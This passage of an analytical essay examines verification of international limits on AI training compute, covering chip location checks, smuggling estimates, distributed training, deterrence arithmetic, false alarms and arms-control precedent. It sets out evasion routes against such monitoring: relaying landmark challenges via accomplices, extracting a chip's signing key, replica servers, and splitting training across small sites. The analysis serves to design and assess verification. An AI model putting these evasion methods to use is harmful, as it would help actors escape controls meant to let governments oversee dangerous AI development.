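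Location checks are cheap. IAPS thinks several dozen landmark servers would be enough to enforce export controls, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. It tentatively estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so 40 servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even the top of that range would cost $12.5 million a year, about the price of 400 H100s at $30,000 each.

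The owner of a smuggled chip can also keep it offline so that it never responds to the landmarks. Landmarks therefore work best with a register of who bought each chip, so that inspectors notice when one stops responding. Suppose the register lists 5 million chips, and repairs and network faults keep 1 per cent of them offline at any time. A smuggler's 5,000 offline chips would then be mixed in with 50,000 that are offline for ordinary reasons. Inspectors could still start by visiting the buyers with the largest number of offline chips.

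### Accomplices and stolen keys

The signature in the second step is essential because timing alone cannot secure a check of this kind against several devices working together, as Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009).

Suppose two landmarks are 3,000 km apart and a device reports that it is exactly halfway between them. Each landmark sends the device a number, timed so that both numbers reach the midpoint together. The device has to combine the two numbers and send the answer to both landmarks. Each landmark is 1,500 km from the midpoint, so the answer should arrive 5 milliseconds after the numbers meet.

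The cheater has one accomplice 300 km west of the midpoint and another 300 km east, with nobody at the midpoint itself. Each accomplice receives the number from the nearer landmark 1 millisecond before the numbers meet, and forwards a copy to the other. The copy travels 600 km and arrives 1 millisecond after they meet. Each accomplice now has both numbers, works out the answer and sends it to the nearer landmark, 1,200 km away. The answer arrives 1 + 4 = 5 milliseconds after the numbers meet, exactly on time.

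Chandran and colleagues showed that an attack like this exists for every scheme in the standard setting, whatever calculation the device has to perform. ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* describes that setting as one in which the cheaters control all the space that honest participants don't occupy. Quantum signals don't prevent such attacks in general. In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010) proved that cheaters can defeat quantum schemes too if they share enough entangled particles (particles whose measurements are linked at a distance). Chandran and colleagues did find methods that work if the landmarks send a burst of data too long for the cheaters to store in full.

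A secret key stops these accomplices because they can't sign the random number without it. If the only copy is inside a chip in Shanghai, a helper in Osaka has to send the number there and wait for the signature, so the reply arrives late. But a laboratory that extracts the key could copy it to a cheap computer in Tokyo, which would answer every landmark promptly while the chip trained models in China. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue. The key is only as safe as the chip's design, as the TEE.fail attack on server processors showed.

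*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by measuring its behaviour. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, so these measurements can serve as a fingerprint that is harder to extract than a stored number. In small tests, the method recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

Small tests can't show how well fingerprinting would work on millions of chips. If one chip in 10,000 happened to match another's fingerprint, a register of 5 million would contain about 500 matches for each. This might still be good enough, because a smuggler would have to get one of the matching chips and keep it in the smuggled chip's place. It would be more serious if a fast computer could imitate a fingerprint. The inspector would then be no better off than if a key had been stolen, so a chip would have to produce its fingerprint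 too quickly for a distant machine to supply it.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require checks on where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. House members introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July, Senate negotiators were reportedly adding it to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026).

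On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress still has to pass the bill, and that it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act does not require timed replies. According to Infobae, the options include inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls its audits "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors will come can move chips before they arrive, so random inspections work better.

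Chip companies have fought the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that signals from the chips would be the cheapest option. They are also the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review.

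Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the basic method on H100s with rented Google servers, so "untested" seems too strong a description of it. The description is fair if it refers to whether the method would hold up against a state that has the chips in its own laboratory.

The industry's commercial objection may be stronger than its technical one. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall column voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects the same to happen with chips. If customers moved to Huawei, the landmarks could not locate their chips at all. This is less of a worry under a treaty that China has joined, since Chinese chips would need the same checks.

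### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers who want to monitor the health of their chips. The customer installs a program that sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the company had developed a way to estimate the chips' location from these measurements and network delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could decline to install it.

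Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, news reports said that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the tool at some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

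Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so 100,000 is a small share. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not announced any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it has given no timetable and has not said how it will verify locations. The tool supports Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, not for the oldest, which includes the H100.

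Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, which is why the Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access on 19 November. Fleet Intelligence can't switch a chip off, and the Chip Security Act doesn't require that ability. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

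### How many chips do smugglers move?

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

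One customer is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling. In November Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. At the hearing he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because it could not carry out some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

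Estimates of the total vary widely, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for half a year and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought, worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the volume, since they include only chips named in the documents. It reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, but importing chips into Southeast Asia is legal and doesn't show that they went on to China.

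One criminal case involves far more equipment than the shipments C4ADS documented. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), American prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say that about $510 million of equipment went on to China in unmarked boxes during a few weeks of spring 2025. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is nearly 13,000 chips. The defendants, who have not been convicted, allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica that deceives someone counting boxes would still fail a landmark's check, because it could not sign the landmark's random number.

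The best-known overall estimate is in a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The highest claims come from Culper Research, a short-seller, a type of investor that makes money when a company's shares fall. Culper alleges that China accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from computing chips in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. That figure, quoted in a Senate Banking Committee document, includes business through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as smuggling. Nvidia calls the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has.

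These numbers show that thousands of chips can disappear from the records of the company that made them. But there were few inspectors and no location checks at the time, so the numbers don't predict what smugglers could do under a treaty.

### What a hidden stock could train

The MIRI researcher says nobody knows how many chips inspectors would miss if governments tried hard to find them all, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Owners would have hidden some of these before the agreement began.

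The working rate used earlier for an H100 is 40 per cent of the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that it can perform on paper. A year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip can do

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

in a year. Ten thousand chips could therefore do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 500,000 about 6 × 10²⁷.

Meta said it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. In a year, the low end of the guess would be enough to train Llama 3.1 three times, or to do a quarter of Grok 4's training. The high end would be enough to train Grok 4 about 12 times. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger, but developers rarely publish the figures.

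A secret project with 10,000 chips would be some years behind the companies of 2026, while one with 500,000 could train a model larger than any whose size is publicly known. Inspectors would have to use the factories' sales records to narrow their estimate of the number of hidden chips, because the chips themselves provide no data.

The guess covers missed chips in all the participating countries, and they would not all belong to one project. Many might be in small groups whose owners have lost track of them or can't afford to run them. Half a million chips in one place would need about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor, which is hard to hide. A secret project also needs chips for experiments and for running the finished model, so it can't use them all for one training run.

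Hidden chips also wear out. There are no good estimates of how fast, but if 10 per cent failed each year and the owner could not replace them, 59 per cent would still work after five years.

### Training over the internet

A cheat might divide 10,000 chips equally among 100 small sites. Each site would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets. Until recently, this would have been useless for training a large model, because the chips would have had to exchange too much data between sites.

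In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, then exchange and average their changes to the weights after every step. For the 200-gigabyte model in the earlier examples, each exchange would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit line, while the calculation might take ten seconds, so the chips would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results. If each step takes ten seconds and the sites average every 500 steps, they exchange data only once every 83 minutes. The 27-minute transfer fits easily within that interval, and rounding the numbers before sending them makes it shorter.

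Companies have since used such methods to train real models. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The run exchanged about 1/400 as much data as ordinary training, and the chips were computing about 83 per cent of the time. The largest published run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with enough hardware could join, and its developers reported that the chips were computing more than 90 per cent of the time over ordinary internet connections.

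By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Thirty-eight H100s could do the same work in a year. These runs show that slow connections no longer prevent distributed training, but not that it works at the scale of a leading model. When many sites train separately, their weights drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Nobody has published how much work would be wasted with hundreds of sites and a much larger model.

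Spreading a project across many sites exposes it in other ways. Each site in the example above would send 200 gigabytes every 83 minutes, or about 3.5 terabytes a day. A telephone company could notice this regular pattern without decrypting anything, although a government could avoid this by using its own cables. More sites also need more staff, who might report the project. If each of 100 sites has a 1 per cent chance per year of someone there reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year is 63 per cent.

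Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because groups of, say, 5,000 chips could work together. For sites already known to inspectors, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of the outside connection. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have an outside connection only fast enough for text. It could still answer users' questions but not efficiently share a training run with other sites. Better versions of DiLoCo would require a lower limit.

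### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means efficiency grows almost threefold each year, and halving every five months means it grows about fivefold.

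A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today takes about 7,900 H100s running for a year. The next table shows how many H100s would be enough later. The sixfold rate is a little faster than the top of Epoch's range. The 1.8-fold rate is what the sixfold rate would become if research slowed to a third of its present speed. The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that progress would slow by about that much if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on leading models.

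| Gain per year | H100s needed after 2 years | H100s needed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2,400 | 400 |
| Threefold | 880 | 33 |
| Sixfold | 220 | 1 |

At the sixfold rate, the task shrinks after five years to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which one H100 could do in a year. One chip is easy to hide, and no count of the world's chips will ever be accurate enough to detect it. At the slowest rate, the cheat still needs 400 chips, or about 50 servers. A hidden stock that lost 10 per cent of its chips each year would therefore become more capable in every row of the table.

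The sixfold case is probably too pessimistic for an inspector. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the past decade's improvements and found that most of the measured gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A gain measured on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore be smaller on a single chip. Part of the past progress also came from companies that could experiment on huge numbers of chips, which they would not have under a treaty.

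The answer also depends on how much computation a dangerous training run takes today. If it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, then after five years of sixfold annual gains it would still require about 100 H100s. Nobody knows the right starting figure, and an error of a factor of 100 equals about two and a half years of progress at that rate.

Limiting chips might also slow the research, but perhaps not by much. The MIRI researcher cites a study of recent algorithmic innovations which found that developers produced about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that about two-thirds needed less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which a university department could own without attracting attention. On these figures, even perfect control of larger groups of chips would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

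The researcher calls this early work with many caveats. One caveat, that ideas which work on a small model often fail on a large one, helps inspectors. Because of it, developers test promising ideas at larger and larger scales before relying on them. Someone with 16 chips can find many candidates but can't easily tell which ones will still work in a run a thousand times bigger. To find out, they would need either a large hidden stock of chips or time on machines that inspectors already watch.

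## How reliable would a monitoring regime have to be?

Inspectors who miss thousands of chips may still prevent most cheating, because a government considering a secret project has to think about what would happen if it were caught. The chance of detection needed to deter a government depends on what it could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

### Cheating only when it looks safe

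Cryptographers have studied this problem for joint calculations by two parties who don't trust each other, such as two hospitals counting the patients they share without exchanging lists. Designers used to assume that an opponent was either semi-honest, following the procedure but trying to learn from what it sees, or malicious, willing to break the procedure in any way. Protection against semi-honest parties takes little computation but is weak, while protection against malicious ones was usually too slow to use.

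Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a model between an adversary that always follows the protocol and one that cheats even if it will be caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described many companies and governments, for which getting caught would be too embarrassing.

In one protocol, Alice prepares ten scrambled copies of the program that does the calculation. Bob picks nine at random, Alice reveals how she made them, and Bob checks them. The two then use the tenth. If Alice has tampered with one copy, she escapes only if Bob leaves that one unchecked, so he catches her about 90 per cent of the time. Using three copies takes roughly a third of the work and still gives Bob a 50 per cent chance of catching her.

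Aumann and Lindell let the user decide how high the chance of detection must be. A natural way to decide is to compare it with the stakes. If the chance is *p*, getting caught costs *L* and cheating brings a gain of *G*, a party that weighs these up will not cheat when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run and would have to pay $5 billion if caught. Any chance of detection above 20 per cent should deter it. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) suggests that catching one attempt in ten can be secure enough. By the same reasoning, this holds only if the penalty is more than ten times the gain.

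If inspectors can stop the run when they detect it, the company gets the $1 billion only when it escapes detection. The condition for deterrence becomes *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, and a detection chance of about 17 per cent is enough. The difference is much larger when the gain exceeds the penalty. If the gain is $20 billion and the company keeps it even when caught, a $5 billion penalty will not deter it even if detection is certain. If it loses the gain when caught, an 80 per cent chance of detection is enough. Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction in their definitions, and observe that bank robbers would have less reason to stop if they could keep the money after their arrest.

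Inspectors usually have months to catch a large project. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each month, they have a 47 per cent chance of noticing it within six months and a 72 per cent chance within a year.

### When the threat of detection is not enough

*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) notes that the covert model assumes a financial penalty or a loss of reputation will deter cheating. A government may reject that assumption if it thinks the first country with a much more powerful AI would permanently dominate the others. No fine or trade sanction would match that gain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what AI negotiators could learn from arms control, adds that a country with a large enough lead might have no reason to accept monitoring at all.

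The threat of punishment won't deter some violators, such as a terrorist group that expects to die in its attack. Inspectors have to prevent the attack by keeping chips away from the group or finding its machines in time.

The penalty may also go unenforced. If the $5 billion fine has just a 10 per cent chance of being imposed, its expected cost to the cheater is at most $500 million, which is less than a gain of $1 billion even if detection is certain. This is a serious problem for any treaty, because big countries can often protect themselves and their allies from punishment.

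### Three thousand checks

Random checks follow the same formula as leaks among many keyholders. When a fraction *f* of the work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 0.1 per cent and 3,000 checks, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent confidence takes 3/*f* checks.

This assumes that a check always detects a violation it examines. If each check detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78 per cent.

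The number of checks needed also depends on what inspectors sample. If they sample from a list of a million jobs, a forbidden training run might be a single entry, and 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting it. But if the run occupies 5,000 of a company's 200,000 chips, it takes up 2.5 per cent of the chip-hours. An inspector who picks chips and hours at random would then need only about 120 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. Sampling by chip-hour therefore makes large violations easy to find, and the violations it misses are mostly small.

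### Thirty thousand false alarms

In Aumann and Lindell's protocols, an honest party is never falsely accused, but physical measurements can't guarantee this. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of lawful work, about the rate in the telemetry study described earlier, will raise 30,000 false alarms over a million lawful workloads. If there are also 1,000 forbidden workloads and it catches 990 of them, only about one alarm in 31 will be real.

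Inspectors can reduce the number of false alarms by running a second test on whatever the first one flags. If the second test wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful work, 300 false alarms remain. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If a weather simulation's power readings resemble those of AI training, its temperature readings may well do so too, since almost all the power turns into heat.

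Even very accurate tests are likely to produce false alarms when there are many of them. If each of the 3,000 random checks has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing for an innocent reason, an honest operator has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. Treating every failed check as proof of cheating would soon lead to accusations against every member of the treaty.

### From an anomaly to an accusation

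A check can fail for innocent reasons. A chip may be faulty, a technician may have installed an update without recording it, or somebody may have lost the disk with the original data. A cheater can offer the same excuses, so inspectors need a way to investigate further before accusing anyone.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, suggest a series of steps:

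1. Ask for an explanation. Past arms treaties had permanent commissions for this.
2. Inspect the suspicious site more intensively, for example by checking a larger sample.
3. Ask for access that the treaty does not normally allow, such as letting people read the operator's code.
4. In an emergency, demand that some or all of the machines be switched off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a cheater can't get away with a long series of doubtful incidents.

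Each step is more expensive and more hostile than the one before. One advantage of the expense is that honest operators will keep better records to avoid it. An operator could refuse to cooperate, but inspectors can treat the refusal itself as a violation, as they do under nuclear rules.

Even when inspectors are sure that somebody broke the rules, they may not know whom to blame. A customer could have deceived the cloud company that owned the machines, or the company could have helped. The company's government might have ordered the work or known nothing about it. Baker and colleagues propose to settle this by requiring the company and its government to report violations. Both are closer to the machines than any foreign inspector, so they should notice a violation earlier. They would share the customer's blame unless they reported it.

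This puts pressure on governments to look for cheating, but it could convict a careless government along with a guilty one. A guilty government might also report a scapegoat once it realised inspectors were getting close.

### Six layers and the weakest route

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

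| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record their own activity | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and the like with the declared work | Some technical problems are unsolved |
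| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | There may be few accomplices, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several layers of monitoring help a great deal if they are independent. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a project, it escapes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. But a single government may be able to defeat several layers at once, since the ministry that supplies doctored chips can also tell employees what to say to inspectors.

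A cheater can also choose the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. It might lie about a declared job, run an undeclared job on declared machines, or build a hidden data centre. If inspectors would catch either of the first two with 90 per cent probability but the hidden data centre with only 30 per cent, the regime's chance of catching such a cheater is about 30 per cent, and better detection of the first two would do little to raise that.

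Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. If a secret project had 200 employees and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 87 per cent. If the government frightened employees enough to cut each one's chance of reporting to 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 2 per cent.

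The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, presents verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences against what they can do. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, it does not claim that a limit on computation could last forever.

### Data centres and weapons

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot yet be verified, but estimates that a crash programme could make verification possible at a few important sites in about a year.

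This forecast is more cautious than it looks, because the report makes several assumptions that favour the cheater: that training across many small sites will work almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms may improve fast, and that a treaty would also have to cover secret military work. But it also assumes governments will cooperate in building the system, including a jointly guarded data centre on neutral ground where automatic tests examine each side's secrets.

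Sometimes a person might have to look at the secrets, and nobody can wipe their memory afterwards. The report discusses using assessors who would reveal only whether an operator had passed and then accept restrictions on where they could work. In extreme cases they might live in isolation for years, though according to the report this would rarely be workable.

For weapons that carry their own AI, the report forecasts that five years of serious effort would improve verification of detailed rules only from "very limited" to "limited". An inspector would have to establish that a model was lawful, that the same model was inside a particular drone, and that soldiers had used the drone lawfully. Checking how soldiers had used it might require records of real operations, which an army would be very reluctant to show to a rival. An agreement on training could therefore be enforceable even if one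 on battlefield use was not.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until it could be built safely. The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the scale Baker and colleagues consider. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost $480,000, so the rule would cover many universities and medium-sized companies.

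Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP on monitored chips would have to report it and hand over the code. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about 18 days. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved techniques to prevent anyone from testing a new method at scale on these chips.

The draft also restricts research, because an idea that lets developers train AI with less compute weakens every limit on chips. In a post about covert projects, a MIRI researcher admits that the organisation has not yet precisely defined forbidden research. One proposal is to place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

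Keeping track of a few hundred people sounds feasible, and most of them would be easy to find, but a state could train replacements. Much useful research also needs fewer than 16 H100s, so monitoring chips would not reveal it. When the MIRI researcher wrote, people were still doing most of the work, as far as he knew. He expected verification to become harder once AI systems could do the research themselves, which is one of his main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

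He argues that the obstacle for now is political will, not physical impossibility. Leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept intrusive inspections, spend billions improving them and threaten violators with force. The draft's penalties escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure.

Leaders who share MIRI's fear would have little reason to cheat. Inspectors mainly need to worry about a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated and the potential gains enormous, and such a leader is also the least likely to let them in. The threat of force would have to deter that leader, but it is hard to make credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

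Countries that never sign are another difficulty. MIRI expects the members to warn them that the coalition will do almost anything to stop them unless they accept monitoring. One reader of the post asked about Latin American drug cartels, which have money, smuggling experience and no treaty obligations. The reader argued that if everyone else stopped, unused chips would be for sale and some researchers would be willing to defect.

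The researcher replied that the chips would not be idle, because the agreement lets people keep running today's models on monitored hardware. He compared the problem to keeping terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. He thought few people had the necessary skills, and most of those who did would face strong social pressure to refuse. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million, which a large cartel might be able to pay. The cartel would have more trouble getting the 14 megawatts of power and the specialists, at least while a dangerous model still takes that many chips.

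### Three inspections or seven

A government cannot calculate how much risk to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty would have to allow visits to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven.

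Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one under the Soviet number of three inspections a year, and a 14 per cent chance under the American number of seven. If one secret test took place every year for ten years, their chance of finding at least one would be 46 per cent or 78 per cent. An expert can calculate these chances but can't say whether 46 per cent is enough, because that depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much else the inspectors might see.

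The two sides also disagreed about other details, such as how inspections would work, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could always point to a cleverer way to cheat. For example, an explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal. The effect was real, but it was much less clear whether anybody could secretly dig a big enough cavity and contain the explosion. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same dispute over AI, where people can cite any imaginable evasion as proof that a treaty is unverifiable.

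Daley also thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Records that show how a country uses its chips may also reveal how often its laboratories run experiments or how reliable its computers are. A government that worries about this will release less data. Its rival then becomes less certain and demands more access, which makes the government worry more. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a country is complying and lets the inspected side check what information left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

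### What earlier treaties did

Past treaties offer some guidance on who should do the inspecting. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written after a workshop in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 verification provisions in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in about 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more than two parties, an international body carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of cases.

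Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Two countries can manage this, but if fifty countries each inspected all the others, they would need 2,450 separate arrangements. International bodies also rely on cameras, seals and other remote equipment eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Continuous monitoring of data centres would suit an international body well.

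Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that although many treaties let a member demand a special inspection of another, members tend not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful protector. They therefore suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Such triggers would need to be very accurate, or inspectors would spend most of their time at innocent sites.

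Staffing could be a problem too. International arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need constant revision as AI changed, whereas the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons are still largely in use.

The comparison counts what treaties contain, not how well they worked. It also includes only agreements that countries concluded, so it can't show how often a dispute over inspections, like the one in 1963, prevented any treaty.

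### Monitoring every computer

A limit of 16 H100s may have to fall over time. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier report on verification says that most ordinary processors and gaming cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that governments will have to revise this as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold each year, even for small models, a limit that fell at the same rate would drop within five years to about a fifteenth of an H100, which a single gaming card would exceed.

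Inspectors would then have to monitor private machines. If they tested 10 billion phones and computers once a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they would get about 10 million false alarms a day. Clearing these would take 500,000 investigators, each handling 20 a day. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known argument that the world might need surveillance on this scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot uninvent a technology.

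Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can produce. Physicists did not know in advance that bombs would be this hard to make. If anyone could have made one at home from common materials, he argues, cities could not have survived, because in any large population a few people would use one whatever the consequences.

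The deterrence condition fails for people who would destroy a city given the chance. If one person in a million is like this, there are about 8,000 of them in the world. To keep the yearly risk of even one success below 1 per cent, the authorities would have to hold each person's yearly chance of success below about 1 in 800,000, a far stricter standard than controlling banknotes or newspapers ever required.

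Bostrom says nobody should be confident that there are no black balls, though he does not claim that one exists. If there is one, he thinks the world would need much stronger global government, and policing that could stop almost anyone before they acted. To illustrate such policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. When they find some, an official watches the feed and decides whether to intervene.

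He estimates that the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. Even at one megabit per second, video from all of them would total 86 million terabytes a day. Keeping one official on duty around the clock for every thousand people would take 34 million staff working 40-hour weeks, and paying each of them $20,000 a year would use 60 per cent of the budget. The price is therefore realistic only if computers do nearly all the watching and raise very few false alarms.

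### Who would watch the monitors?

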